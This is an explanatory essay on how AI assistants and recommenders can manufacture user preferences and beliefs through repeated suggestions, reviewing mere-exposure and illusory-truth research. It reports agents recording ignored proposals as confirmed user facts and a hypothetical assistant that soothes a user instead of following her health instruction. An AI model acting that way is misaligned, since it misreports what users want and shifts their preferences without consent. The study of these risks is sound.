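# Preferences Manufactured by Repetition and Feedback Loops Between Users and AI Systems

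## The loop between suggestion, choice and inferred preference

Many AI products record how a person behaves, infer what the person likes, and use the inference to choose what to show next. The two main kinds are recommender systems and AI assistants. A recommender system, such as a video feed, is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually based on records of past behaviour. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational system built on a language model that answers, advises and suggests. For both, a preference is only a disposition to favour one option over another, which the system infers from choices, ratings or statements. The inference becomes difficult when the system's own suggestions caused some of those choices.

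Suppose a user plans the week's dinners with an AI assistant every Sunday, and the assistant always starts by suggesting a high-protein plan. The user never asked for protein, but the plan looks fine, so they accept it five weeks in a row. Their stored profile now says "prefers high-protein meals". That line is easy to defend after five acceptances, and it may be right, but it doesn't record that the assistant made the same suggestion each time.

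### Once round the loop

The system suggests something, the user responds, the system records the response and infers a preference from it, and the system then uses that preference to select the next suggestion. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the system's output changes the user's behaviour, which becomes the system's next input.

The assistant has to suggest something in week one, and its reason for suggesting protein may have nothing to do with this user. Protein could be a popular default, or the choice could be chance. The user can then accept or reject protein, but the assistant never asks which option they would prefer.

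People seldom answer a suggestion with anything as clear as "yes, always do that". In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled about 1,800 real ChatGPT conversations and used language models to find 395 places where the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted the proposal in 7.3% of cases, carried on in the proposed direction in 41.3%, and ignored the proposal in 24.3%. The study excluded advice for the user to follow, so the shares for meal plans could well differ. Still, the meal planner would probably reply with something like "great, send me the shopping list", and it is unclear whether that accepts anything beyond this week's plan.

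Systems differ in what they record at this point. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that offers people reusable fragments of their past prompts, logs whether they accept, reject, replace or revise each one, and ranks later suggestions accordingly. *MAESTRO* (2026), on assistants that adapt their on-screen menus to the user, has a stricter rule that only wants and constraints the user puts into words are recorded, so selecting an option does not count as a preference. Under that rule, the meal planner's five acceptances would leave the profile empty. The drawback is that the system learns little about people who never say what they want.

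Looser systems can record far more than the user agreed to. Chen and colleagues gave two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, simulated conversation histories of 18 sessions each. In some histories, the user ignored the assistant's proposal. The agents kept 22–65% of these ignored proposals in memory, depending on the agent and the underlying model, and stored 86–100% of those they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. If agents can record an ignored suggestion as the user's own, they can much more easily do so with one the user cheerfully accepted five times.

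The assistant then infers what the user prefers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the donated ChatGPT data of 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without any request that the researchers could detect. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Among the looser entries, "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana", and a request for cheap meal suggestions that would give more energy became a wish to improve energy levels by adjusting diet. Both are reasonable guesses. But a memory can be faithful to what the user typed and still owe its content to the assistant, as with the meal planner's five typed acceptances.

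Once an inference is in the profile, it influences the next version. *KVUse* (2026), which describes a recommender built on a language model, prints the prompt for this step. The model receives the current profile and the items the user has engaged with since, and must write one coherent paragraph that accounts for both. The prompt forbids any mention of the update, the previous profile or the passage of time. After a few rounds, readers can't tell which parts of the paragraph come from last week's behaviour and which come from a default in week one. Dash and colleagues found weak evidence of the same inheritance in ChatGPT's memory. On average, 47% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the message that triggered it. The share rose to 84% when they compared the entry with the user's whole history, including earlier memories, but any longer text would share more words.

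The system then uses the inferred preference to choose its next suggestion. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that can refine a restaurant search. Stored preferences can also determine choices that the user never connected with them. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday decisions and varied only what the assistant's memory held about the user. Where the right choice depended on the person's values, two of the models picked an option for the user in 80% and 95% of cases, but they never did so with neutral memory.

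In week six the assistant suggests a high-protein plan again, this time because it has inferred that the user prefers one. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents this kind of "closed loop" as a strength, because memory grows with use and steers the system towards increasingly relevant preferences. That assumes the preferences came from the user. (Where the user's responses also serve as data for a system that keeps learning, machine-learning researchers speak of auto-induced distributional shift.) ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, which is a real safeguard against plain mistakes. It probably helps less here, because someone who has eaten high-protein dinners for five weeks is unlikely to see "prefers high-protein meals" as an error.

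### Four explanations of one record

At least four different histories could lie behind the five acceptances.

After five weeks of grilled chicken and lentils, the user may have come to like such dinners more, and would keep cooking them if the assistant disappeared. This would be a real preference shift, as distinct from a change in what the records show.

Alternatively, the user's beliefs may have changed. The assistant introduced each plan with a remark that protein keeps people full, and by the third week the user believes it. The user likes the taste no more than before but chooses the food to stay full. The user's preference has really changed, but it depends on the belief and would probably disappear if the user stopped believing it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report this sort of dependence from their earlier research, in which students' educational preferences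 rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and correcting those theories changed the preferences.

Alternatively, only the user's expressed choice may have changed. The user may still prefer pasta and consider it healthy, but accept the plan because it is Sunday evening, the plan is already there, and agreeing takes one word.

Alternatively, the user may not have changed at all, and the records may only reflect what the assistant showed. The user may always have liked high-protein food, or may have been willing to agree to any sensible plan, including mushroom risotto. The record isn't enough to tell which is true, because it contains no response to a risotto. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias, and it arises because users can respond only to what the system shows them.

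A person can accept a suggestion for convenience in week one and come to like it by week five. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing an option sometimes makes a person value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. This condition would apply to a person with no strong views about dinner.

It helps to see where each explanation would enter a formal model of the user. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, a paper on memory for personalised assistants, write the assistant's belief about a user as

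bₜ(zₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

where zₜ is the user's preference state at interaction t, oₜ is what the assistant observes (a choice, say, or a statement) and bₜ is the belief about the state. Read from the right, the formula takes the previous belief, allows for the user having changed since, and reweights the result by how probable the new observation is under each possible state.

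The formula has no separate term for the assistant's own suggestion. Because the suggestion is missing from p(oₜ | zₜ), the formula does not distinguish between a high-protein plan that the user requested and one that the assistant put first, which the user may have accepted because it was convenient or because there were few other options. The suggestion is also missing from p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁), so the user's preferences may drift, but the formula cannot represent a taste or belief that the assistant instilled. Lu and colleagues offer the formula as a design rationale and do not compute it; a trained language model reads the history and writes the memory directly. The formula still fairly represents the usual assumption that the system learns about the user from observations without influencing the user.

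In Kanwal and Tran's model, the user's next preferences θ and next beliefs b both depend on the AI's action and on how the interaction presents it. Because θ and b are separate variables, the model can distinguish a change in taste from a change in belief. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also let the AI's actions change the user, but they combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". That is enough for their main question, which is whose evaluation should count when a person changes, but it would not distinguish a new liking for chicken from a new belief about protein. In both models, the system never observes the user's inner state and must infer it from the user's acceptances.

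### Wanting something and standing by it

Knowing that a user's taste has changed is not enough to know whether the user approves of the change. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own desires after considering it and the reasons for it. People often have desires they do not approve of. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie while wishing that one did not. If the craving came back every afternoon for years, an observer counting cookies would correctly record a strong, consistent preference, even though the person regarded the craving as a nuisance. Philosophers disagree about what this approval is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* contrast accounts based on a desire about one's desires, a judgement of value, and a policy one lives by.

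Despite cases like the cookie, people commonly take stability over time as a sign of endorsement, for decent reasons. Moods and appetites vary, so a choice that someone makes on many occasions probably does not depend on any one of them. Repetition also gives people chances to reconsider. Someone who regrets the plan on Wednesday can refuse it on Sunday, so after five Sundays without a refusal, it looks as though they have reconsidered the plan five times and kept it.

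Designers of personalised systems routinely rely on the first of these reasons. Lu and colleagues describe preferences as forming "through repeated choices", and their memory records are intended to help an assistant distinguish a disposition based on repeated explicit statements from one inferred from a single choice. The voice assistant in *VISAGENT* (2026) separately stores recurring choices that the system infers from multiple interactions. The design in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* keeps one summary of the user that resets when a session ends and another that persists, in order to separate passing context from stable signal. A suggestion that the assistant repeats and the user accepts in every session would presumably be recorded in the persistent summary. None of these designers claims that a durable preference is one the user endorses. People usually make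 that assumption later, without stating it, when they read "prefers high-protein meals" as a statement of what the user stands behind.

Both reasons for trusting stability are weaker in the meal-planning case. The user's moods varied over the five Sundays but the opening suggestion did not, so the suggestion may have kept the choices steady. A one-word yes at the start of a conversation also involves little review. System-produced consistency is agreement among a user's choices or statements over time that exists because a system kept prompting them. It is weak evidence of endorsement to the extent that it would have appeared whether or not the user approved.

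Asking users afterwards whether they approve may not reveal a problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, but she is truly satisfied and approves of what happened. Her earlier self would be horrified. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement from the perspective of the person's final state, so the later Alice could pass that test. They therefore add separate limits, including a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

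When a system helped to cause a consistent choice, we need to ask which of the four histories took place and whether the user would approve of the resulting preference on reflection. The first question is factual, and answering one does not settle the other. Kanwal and Tran insist that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and many people are glad to have tastes that someone else pushed on them. The person with the cookie craving would like to be rid of it, even though it may not have come from any system. The meal planner may have acquired a taste worth keeping, or may choose as they do only because they are tired on Sundays.

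## How repeated exposure increases liking

If the meal planner did come to like high-protein dinners, repetition may have been the cause. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. It requires no argument or reward, so any system that decides what a person sees again could produce it without anyone intending to. However, most of the evidence comes from studies of things people had no prior opinion about, such as nonsense words and strangers' faces.

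### Zajonc's experiments

Modern research on the effect starts with the psychologist Robert Zajonc's monograph *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). Zajonc began with correlations. For example, high-school students preferred flowers whose names often appeared in print, rating roses 5.55 out of 6 but cowslips only 2.54. People might like roses because there are so many of them, or growers might plant so many because people like them. Recommender data are ambiguous in the same way, since a video may be popular because of its placement. To find out which caused which, Zajonc had to control the exposure himself.

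Zajonc's first experiment used twelve seven-letter nonsense words. Each of 72 people saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once, in random order, and never saw the remaining two. Each time, they saw the word on a card for about two seconds and repeated it after the experimenter. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. The more often people had seen a word, the better they guessed its meaning to be. Zajonc had rotated the words between frequencies, so he could compare ratings of the same word at different frequencies. All twelve words got higher ratings after 5, 10 or 25 exposures than after 0, 1 or 2, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

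Words get easier to pronounce with practice, which might have explained the first result. In the second experiment, people therefore only looked at Chinese-style characters, and 11 of the 12 still got higher ratings with repetition. The third experiment asked viewers how much they might like the men in 12 yearbook photographs, and ratings rose for 9 of them. This result is probably the most relevant to preferences because the question was about liking, whereas someone guessing the meaning of a Turkish adjective can use familiarity as a hint without liking the word.

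Zajonc found that ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional exposure matters less than the one before. He used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people have already met many times. Under the logarithmic rule, ten extra exposures raise the rating of something a person has met once about 240 times as much as the rating of something they have met a thousand times. By this reasoning, repeated mentions by an assistant could increase a user's liking for a dish they have never heard of far more than their liking for pasta.

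### The shape of the curve

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of about .26 between exposure and liking. This is a moderate effect, in which exposure explains less than 10% of the variation in liking.

A logarithm keeps rising for ever, and Bornstein already suspected that boredom sets a limit. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found an upside-down U. In its simplest form,

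liking ≈ a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures and b and c are both positive. Liking rises at first, peaks at n = b/2c, and then falls. The usual explanation, which *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of music streaming, sets out, combines two processes. Growing familiarity raises liking, while tedium from overexposure lowers it and eventually wins.

Montoya and colleagues found the curve for every kind of visual stimulus but not for sounds, and only for exposures shorter than 10 seconds or longer than a minute. It appeared only when people gave their ratings after seeing everything. The peak also varies. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), which summarises this literature for an experiment on voting, reports that the effect is reliable at about 10 exposures and can reverse for some kinds of stimulus, especially from 30 upwards. It adds that the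 models cannot easily handle a famous politician whom people encounter tens of thousands of times. A quadratic curve would predict extreme dislike at that point, which can't be right in general. Someone who opens an app several times a day could pass 30 exposures within a couple of weeks.

Music streaming partly fits the curve. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that the probability of listening to newly released albums rises and then falls over successive exposures, whereas for classic rock it only declines. Listeners presumably already knew the classic rock. The probability of listening is only a rough measure of liking, however, since people also move on when something newer comes out.

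### Why familiar things become more likeable

Zajonc thought that animals are wary of anything new, and that if nothing bad happens, the wariness fades and their attitude toward the new thing improves. He cited young ravens, which fly up from an unfamiliar bottle or camera and stare at it for hours before they approach. He also measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in people who saw nonsense words up to 25 times each. Their reaction to a word shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. This is consistent with fading wariness, but curiosity can also cause arousal, so the measurements do not show that anyone felt uneasy at first.

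Zajonc argued that when people and animals turn towards new things, as they often do, they are checking for danger rather than showing a preference. He cited data in which the more one group explored a word, character or face, the less another group tended to like it, with correlations between −.60 and −.69.

The main rival explanation is based on processing fluency, the felt ease of perceiving or understanding something. Repetition makes a thing easier to process. In one version of the theory, people enjoy this ease. In another, they do not realise that repetition caused it and mistake it for a sign that they like the thing. The second version implies that repetition should increase liking more when people are unaware of the earlier exposures.

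Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that liking depends more on whether a person has met something more often than the alternatives than on how many times they have met it. The wariness and fluency explanations consider only the number of exposures. Mrkva and Van Boven first compared older experiments in which Chinese characters appeared nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave these characters an average of 0.77 when the others in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. These numbers come from different experiments with different participants, so Mrkva and Van Boven also ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute frequency independently. Relative frequency increased liking, and absolute frequency had no significant effect.

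Mrkva and Van Boven propose that frequent items stand out, which both raises liking and makes judgements more extreme. For neutral or pleasant things, the two effects work in the same direction. For unpleasant things they oppose each other, which would explain why exposure does less for things people dislike. Simple wariness and fluency accounts have trouble with that finding because they predict that liking rises for everything. Mrkva and Van Boven claim only a partial explanation, and fluency still accounted for some of the effect in their analyses.

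The effect also seems to depend on what people do with the repeated item. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* describes six experiments in which repetition increased liking for letters, non-words and abstract images more when people rehearsed them mentally. The fluency theory, which holds that people mistake ease of processing for liking, does not predict this. Zajonc rejected that theory in a later review, *Mere Exposure* (2001), and suggested that the effect might be a form of conditioning in which the absence of anything unpleasant acts as a reward.

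### The dispute over awareness

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) found evidence against a role for conscious thought in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*. They showed each of 24 people ten irregular octagons, flashing each octagon five times for one millisecond through dimming filters. They then showed each octagon in plain view beside a new one and asked which the person liked better and which they had seen before. People identified the old octagon 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time.

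Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments and found no effect for stimuli that people did not recognise. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, criticised the usual practice of checking awareness with a memory test, since a person may glimpse a shape and later forget it. The researchers hid shapes by showing them to one eye while flashing bright patterns at the other, and instead asked after every trial whether the person had seen a shape. Among about 1,000 students, liking rose slightly with exposure to visible shapes but not to hidden ones. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that awareness matters. In a later experiment with faces, they again found the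 effect only when people were aware of the faces.

In three experiments for a doctoral thesis, *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, Pestonji (2022) found no mere-exposure effect with stimuli above or below the threshold of conscious perception. The effect appeared only when Pestonji followed the designs of two earlier studies that had reported strong effects. It is probably real but more sensitive to procedure than textbooks suggest.

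People can see an assistant's suggestions, so they might be able to protect themselves by noticing the repetition. If people mistake the ease of processing something familiar for liking it, a label such as "suggested five times already" should help by telling them where the ease came from. But a main support for that theory was the claim that unseen exposures work especially well, which now looks doubtful. It is therefore unclear how much such a label would help.

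### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Repetition seems to increase liking more when there are gaps between exposures. Palumbo, Di Domenico and colleagues (2021), in *When twice is better than once*, asked 27 younger and 27 older adults to rate nonwords for liking on a nine-point scale. Some nonwords came up twice in a row and others returned after six intervening items. Ratings increased the second time for 50% of the spaced nonwords and only 4% of the consecutive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of spacing, because people who rate the same word again within seconds tend to repeat their answer, and the measure counted increases without subtracting decreases. Still, it gives no reason to expect much from a pop-up that repeats within a minute, whereas the meal planner's suggestions came a week apart.

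The effect of repetition also depends on when people are asked for their judgment. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, a 2026 study of brain responses to photographs, notes that ratings tend to fall when people judge the same image repeatedly and rise when they look first and judge afterwards. An app that requests a thumbs-up every time is closer to repeated judging.

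The effect of repeated exposure also depends on how much people like something to begin with. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin et al., 2015), 40 people smelled seven pens in six sessions, each at least a day apart. Six pens smelled of cheese, faeces, leather, lilac, shampoo or strawberry, and the seventh was blank. All seven became more familiar, but pleasantness ratings rose significantly only for lilac, shampoo and the blank pen, and slightly for leather. They did not rise for the foul odours or for strawberry, which people had liked most from the start.

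Strawberry's ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much, although on average they still had 95 points left on a 600-point scale, and the largest gain for any pen was 111. A more serious weakness is that people smelled every pen in every session, so the study had no unrepeated odour for comparison. Somewhat oddly, the blank pen gained most, perhaps partly because participants were getting used to the laboratory.

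### Headlines, votes and feeds

Pfister and colleagues tested whether exposure could affect a choice between people. In four preregistered online experiments, participants imagined living in a country called Rifaa and paged through 40 issues of its newspaper. They were asked to follow five companies' share prices, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the best performer. Each page also carried a headline that mentioned either Smith or Jones. The researchers randomly chose which name would appear more often, and at the end asked participants to vote for one of the two as the country's leader.

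| Tone of the headlines | Headlines with the frequent name | Voters | Votes for the frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 38 of 40 | 88 | 81.8% |
| Clearly negative | 38 of 40 | 89 | 41.6% |
| Balanced | 38 of 40 | 144 | 63.2% |
| Balanced | 40 of 40 | 143 | 69.2% |

The 81.8% probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the frequent name also appeared beside good news. The balanced headlines give a fairer estimate. With negative headlines, the frequent name had no advantage, as its 41.6% share was not statistically different from an even split. In the last experiment, participants did not see the second name until the ballot, which resembles using an assistant that has only ever proposed one option.

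These numbers are striking because forty exposures should, if anything, have been too many for a strong result. But the voters had no party, no policies and no stake in the outcome, and they voted straight after the last page. Pfister and colleagues doubt that the finding extends to committed partisans. They also describe a field experiment in Japan in which Twitter users followed a politician for a month. The users felt warmer towards the politician afterwards, but the researchers detected no change in how they voted.

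Recent studies of digital feeds mostly repeat a message, which makes it hard to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of content. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, sent 228 people in Romania an article a day for two weeks. Readers of favourable articles about dietary supplements became somewhat more positive about them (a standardised change of 0.30), while readers of critical articles became much more negative (1.02). Both groups read about supplements repeatedly, so familiarity alone cannot have mattered much compared with what the articles said. Neither group changed significantly on a test of automatic associations. About a third of those who enrolled dropped out, which may have left a more compliant sample.

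*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) examines how repeated encounters with similarly biased online content influence opinions and votes. Repetition can also make a claim seem truer, but most studies of that effect never check whether ratings such as liking rise as well, according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulates social media users with language models. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), which applies psychological findings to recommender systems, gives a rough idea of the effect of exposure alone. It cites advertising research that found an average gain of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for each additional exposure. The gain fell to 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

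### From nonsense words to dinners and careers

Of the preferences considered here, food has the most direct evidence. Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen (2026), in *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, recruited Danish adults who moderately liked legumes and did not know fava beans. One group ate the beans plain, another with barbecue spice, and a third with rapeseed oil, in 12 small meals over three weeks. Only the plain group's preference for the beans rose significantly.

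The result is encouraging for efforts to get people to eat more beans, but no group went without fava beans, so the researchers could not separate the effect of eating them from the effect of taking part. Five of the 27 people in the plain group also dropped out, compared with none in the other two groups. If they left because they were sick of plain beans, the results from the remaining 22 would overstate how much the whole group liked them.

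Repeated eating can also change how people rank foods they already know, and not always in favour of those they liked most at first. The 2025 review *How we learn to like* describes a week-long study of breads with different amounts of salt. On the first day people ate least of the bread they liked least, but by the fifth day they ate as much of it as of the bread they had liked most. In other studies the sweetest soda lost the most appeal, and weak iced tea became better liked than strong.

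The meal planner case suits the effect fairly well. The person has no strong views about dinner, the suggestions are spaced out, and five is far too few to cause much boredom. They also eat the food, which is a richer experience than reading its name. A small but real gain in liking is plausible, especially if the dishes were new to them. Zajonc found that liking rises with the logarithm of exposure, so if they grew up on grilled chicken, five more plates would probably change very little.

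Career choices are much further from what the studies tested. Someone choosing between medicine and law usually has years of impressions of both, hears arguments on each side and bears the consequences of a mistake. Content outweighed exposure in the supplement study, and negative headlines removed the frequent candidate's advantage, so hearing "law" more often is unlikely to decide the matter. Exposure could more easily affect which careers a person considers. A student who has never thought about actuarial work, and whose assistant mentions it every week but rarely mentions competing careers, may start to find it appealing before learning what actuaries do. Once the student looks into the work, what they learn should matter more than the repetition, but without the repeated mentions they might never have looked into it, or might have looked into something else.

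## How repeated claims come to seem true

With each high-protein plan, the assistant told the meal planner that protein keeps people full. If the user came to believe this, repetition may have helped, whether or not the claim is right. People tend to judge repeated statements truer than comparable new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.37. This means that repetition raises truth ratings, on average, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The effect is small, but a single earlier encounter with a statement is enough to produce it.

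### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the original experiment in 1977, which Hassan and Barber (2021) describe in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. People judged the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"; it is a rodent). They returned for two more sessions, in which half of the statements were ones they had already judged. Their truth ratings for the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for the false ones as for the true ones.

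Most later experiments separate reading a statement from judging its truth. People read a list of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. After a break of minutes or weeks, they rate the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Researchers swap the lists between participants, so each statement is old for some people and new for others. The difference in ratings between old and new statements must then come from the earlier reading.

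Ye and colleagues found a suspicious pattern in these experiments. Small studies, whose estimates are noisy, reported larger effects than big ones. This is what one would expect if researchers mostly publish small studies that find something, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a significant result. To correct for it, Ye and colleagues used a method called PEESE, which in essence fits the line

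g = β₀ + β₁ × SE²

where SE is the standard error of an estimate, a measure of its noise. The intercept β₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study with no noise at all. It came out at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

Many papers did not report the numbers this calculation needed. Of the 366 effect sizes, 136 lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked a correlation, so Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values from the other studies. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because of such gaps. They worried that the papers that do report their variances might be the more careful ones, in which case using their numbers to fill the gaps would inflate the result. When Ye and colleagues tried the lowest and highest observed values instead,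 the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. A large error therefore seems unlikely, though the second decimal place is unreliable.

The effect also varies a lot between set-ups. Ye and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the true effect at about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Some of the features they examined clearly changed the effect, and others made surprisingly little difference.

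| Feature of the experiment | Size of the effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Task at the first encounter | judging truth 0.10; an unrelated task 0.42; only reading 0.47 |
| Cue to truth at the first encounter | cue that it is false −0.18; no cue 0.43; cue that it is true 0.70 |
| Kind of statement | news headlines 0.17; trivia and similar 0.41; claims such as opinions 0.47 |
| Time on screen at the first encounter | up to 5 seconds 0.39; longer 0.48; reader's own pace 0.34 |
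| Delay before the test | none 0.46; same day 0.33; within a week 0.36; over a week 0.25 |

A negative number means that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. Each figure is a simple average for its group, so studies in one row may also differ on the factors in other rows. Whether the statement was true made no significant difference, and neither did rewording it.

### More repetitions, longer delays

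Hassan and Barber tested what happens when people see a claim more than two or three times, the point where most experiments stop. In the larger of their two experiments, people rated how interesting they found trivia statements that appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times within about an hour. A week later, 57 of them rated the truth of these and of new statements on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, and statements seen once averaged 4.26. After 9, 18 and 27 viewings, the averages were 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first viewing raised the average about as much as the next 26 combined, and viewings beyond the ninth made no significant difference. The increase is roughly logarithmic, as it is for liking.

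*The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, by Fazio, Pillai and Patel, tested repetition in a setting closer to ordinary life than an hour of trivia on a screen. Participants received five text messages a day for 15 days, each with a trivia statement and a request to rate how interesting it was. On day 16, 435 people judged the statements, which they had by then seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Each doubling added a similar amount to the truth ratings, for true and false statements alike. Ratings were similar whether the texts came on consecutive days or every few days, but the daily ones also came closest to the test, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the meal planner's situation, because a single sender repeated plain claims to people's phones over two weeks.

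The effect of a single exposure shrinks over a month. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), people sorted 64 statements by topic, then rated the truth of different statements from that set immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Among the 567 people analysed, repeated statements scored higher than new ones on a 7-point scale by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ye and colleagues found no consistent fading across studies, but those studies differed in many other ways. Henderson and colleagues varied the delay for the same people with the same materials, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that the effect of a claim an assistant makes once will mostly wear off within a month, but that roughly two-fifths of the original boost remains after a week, when a weekly reminder would arrive.

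### Prior knowledge and differences between people

Repetition makes statements seem truer even when they contradict what people know, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, concluded from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition increases belief in all kinds of statement. An earlier study by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand had found no increase for absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square. Both findings could be right, because a slight rise in belief would not change most people's rating of an absurd statement from "definitely false".

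Conviction does not seem to block the effect either. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed claims from both sides of the climate debate to people who accepted climate science, and tested them 15 minutes later. In the larger of two experiments, with 110 such people, one earlier viewing raised the average rating of sceptical claims from 3.18 to 3.78 on a six-point scale, and that of claims that agreed with climate science from 3.70 to 4.56. People still believed their own side more, but their convictions did not significantly reduce the boost from repetition. Even the participants most alarmed about climate change rated repeated sceptical claims higher. Jiang and colleagues excluded over a third of respondents, mostly for failing a check against bots, and nobody knows whether the shift would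 have lasted a month.

The effect of repetition varies between people. In Henderson and colleagues' one-month study, 85% of participants gave repeated statements higher ratings overall, but by the final session the share was 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested 113 people and then another 430 in five sessions over 33 days. The strength of the effect was a stable trait that ranged from practically absent in some people to large in others. They found no one for whom repetition reliably lowered belief. A preference for things that are easy to process modestly predicted the trait. The average of 0.37 is therefore a poor guide to any one user, and the same weekly remark about protein could have no effect on one person and a considerable effect on another.

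### Ease and connections

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in, which may also increase liking. People learn that true statements tend to be easier to take in, so they treat ease as a sign of truth even when a statement is easy only because they have read it before. Even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand, which supports this explanation. The effect can also reverse in people who have learned to associate ease with falsehood.

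Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed the referential theory, an account based on connections in memory. A statement links several ideas, such as protein, fullness and dinner. Each repetition strengthens these links, and people judge a statement true when its ideas are coherently linked. On this view, repeating the same words in a way that connects them differently should not make the statement seem truer, and some evidence supports this.

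The two accounts are hard to separate, because well-connected ideas are also easier to process. Hassan and Barber present ease as the result of the connections. The evidence does count against the idea that the look or sound of the words is what matters. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio showed 262 people news headlines three times each, either in identical words or as worded by different news outlets. Identical headlines later averaged 3.84 on a six-point scale, paraphrased ones 3.81 and new ones 3.64. Assistants seldom repeat a sentence exactly, and this result suggests that they don't need to for the effect to occur.

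Neither account, as psychologists usually state it, explains why later repetitions add less. Fazio and colleagues showed this by turning the common assumptions into a computer model for their texting experiment. Each statement is a list of 100 features, and every encounter leaves a copy in memory that keeps about 60% of them. When the simulated person judges a statement, the model compares it with every copy in memory and adds up the matches into a single number I, which stands for familiarity. The truth rating is then

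rating = T + M × (I − I₀)

where I₀ is the familiarity of the other statements so far, T is an average rating and M sets how much familiarity matters. In this version every repetition leaves an equally good copy, and the model failed to reproduce the flattening curve. It succeeded when each new copy became poorer the more familiar the statement already was, as if people paid less attention to things they had read before. Fazio and colleagues are careful to say that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

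In Henderson and colleagues' one-month study, the effect of repetition on perceived truth was largest immediately after exposure, when people were most likely to notice that they had just read the statements. Some psychologists had expected people to discount the ease of processing a statement when they knew where that ease came from. Noticing that an assistant repeats itself may therefore be a weak defence.

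### What weakens the effect

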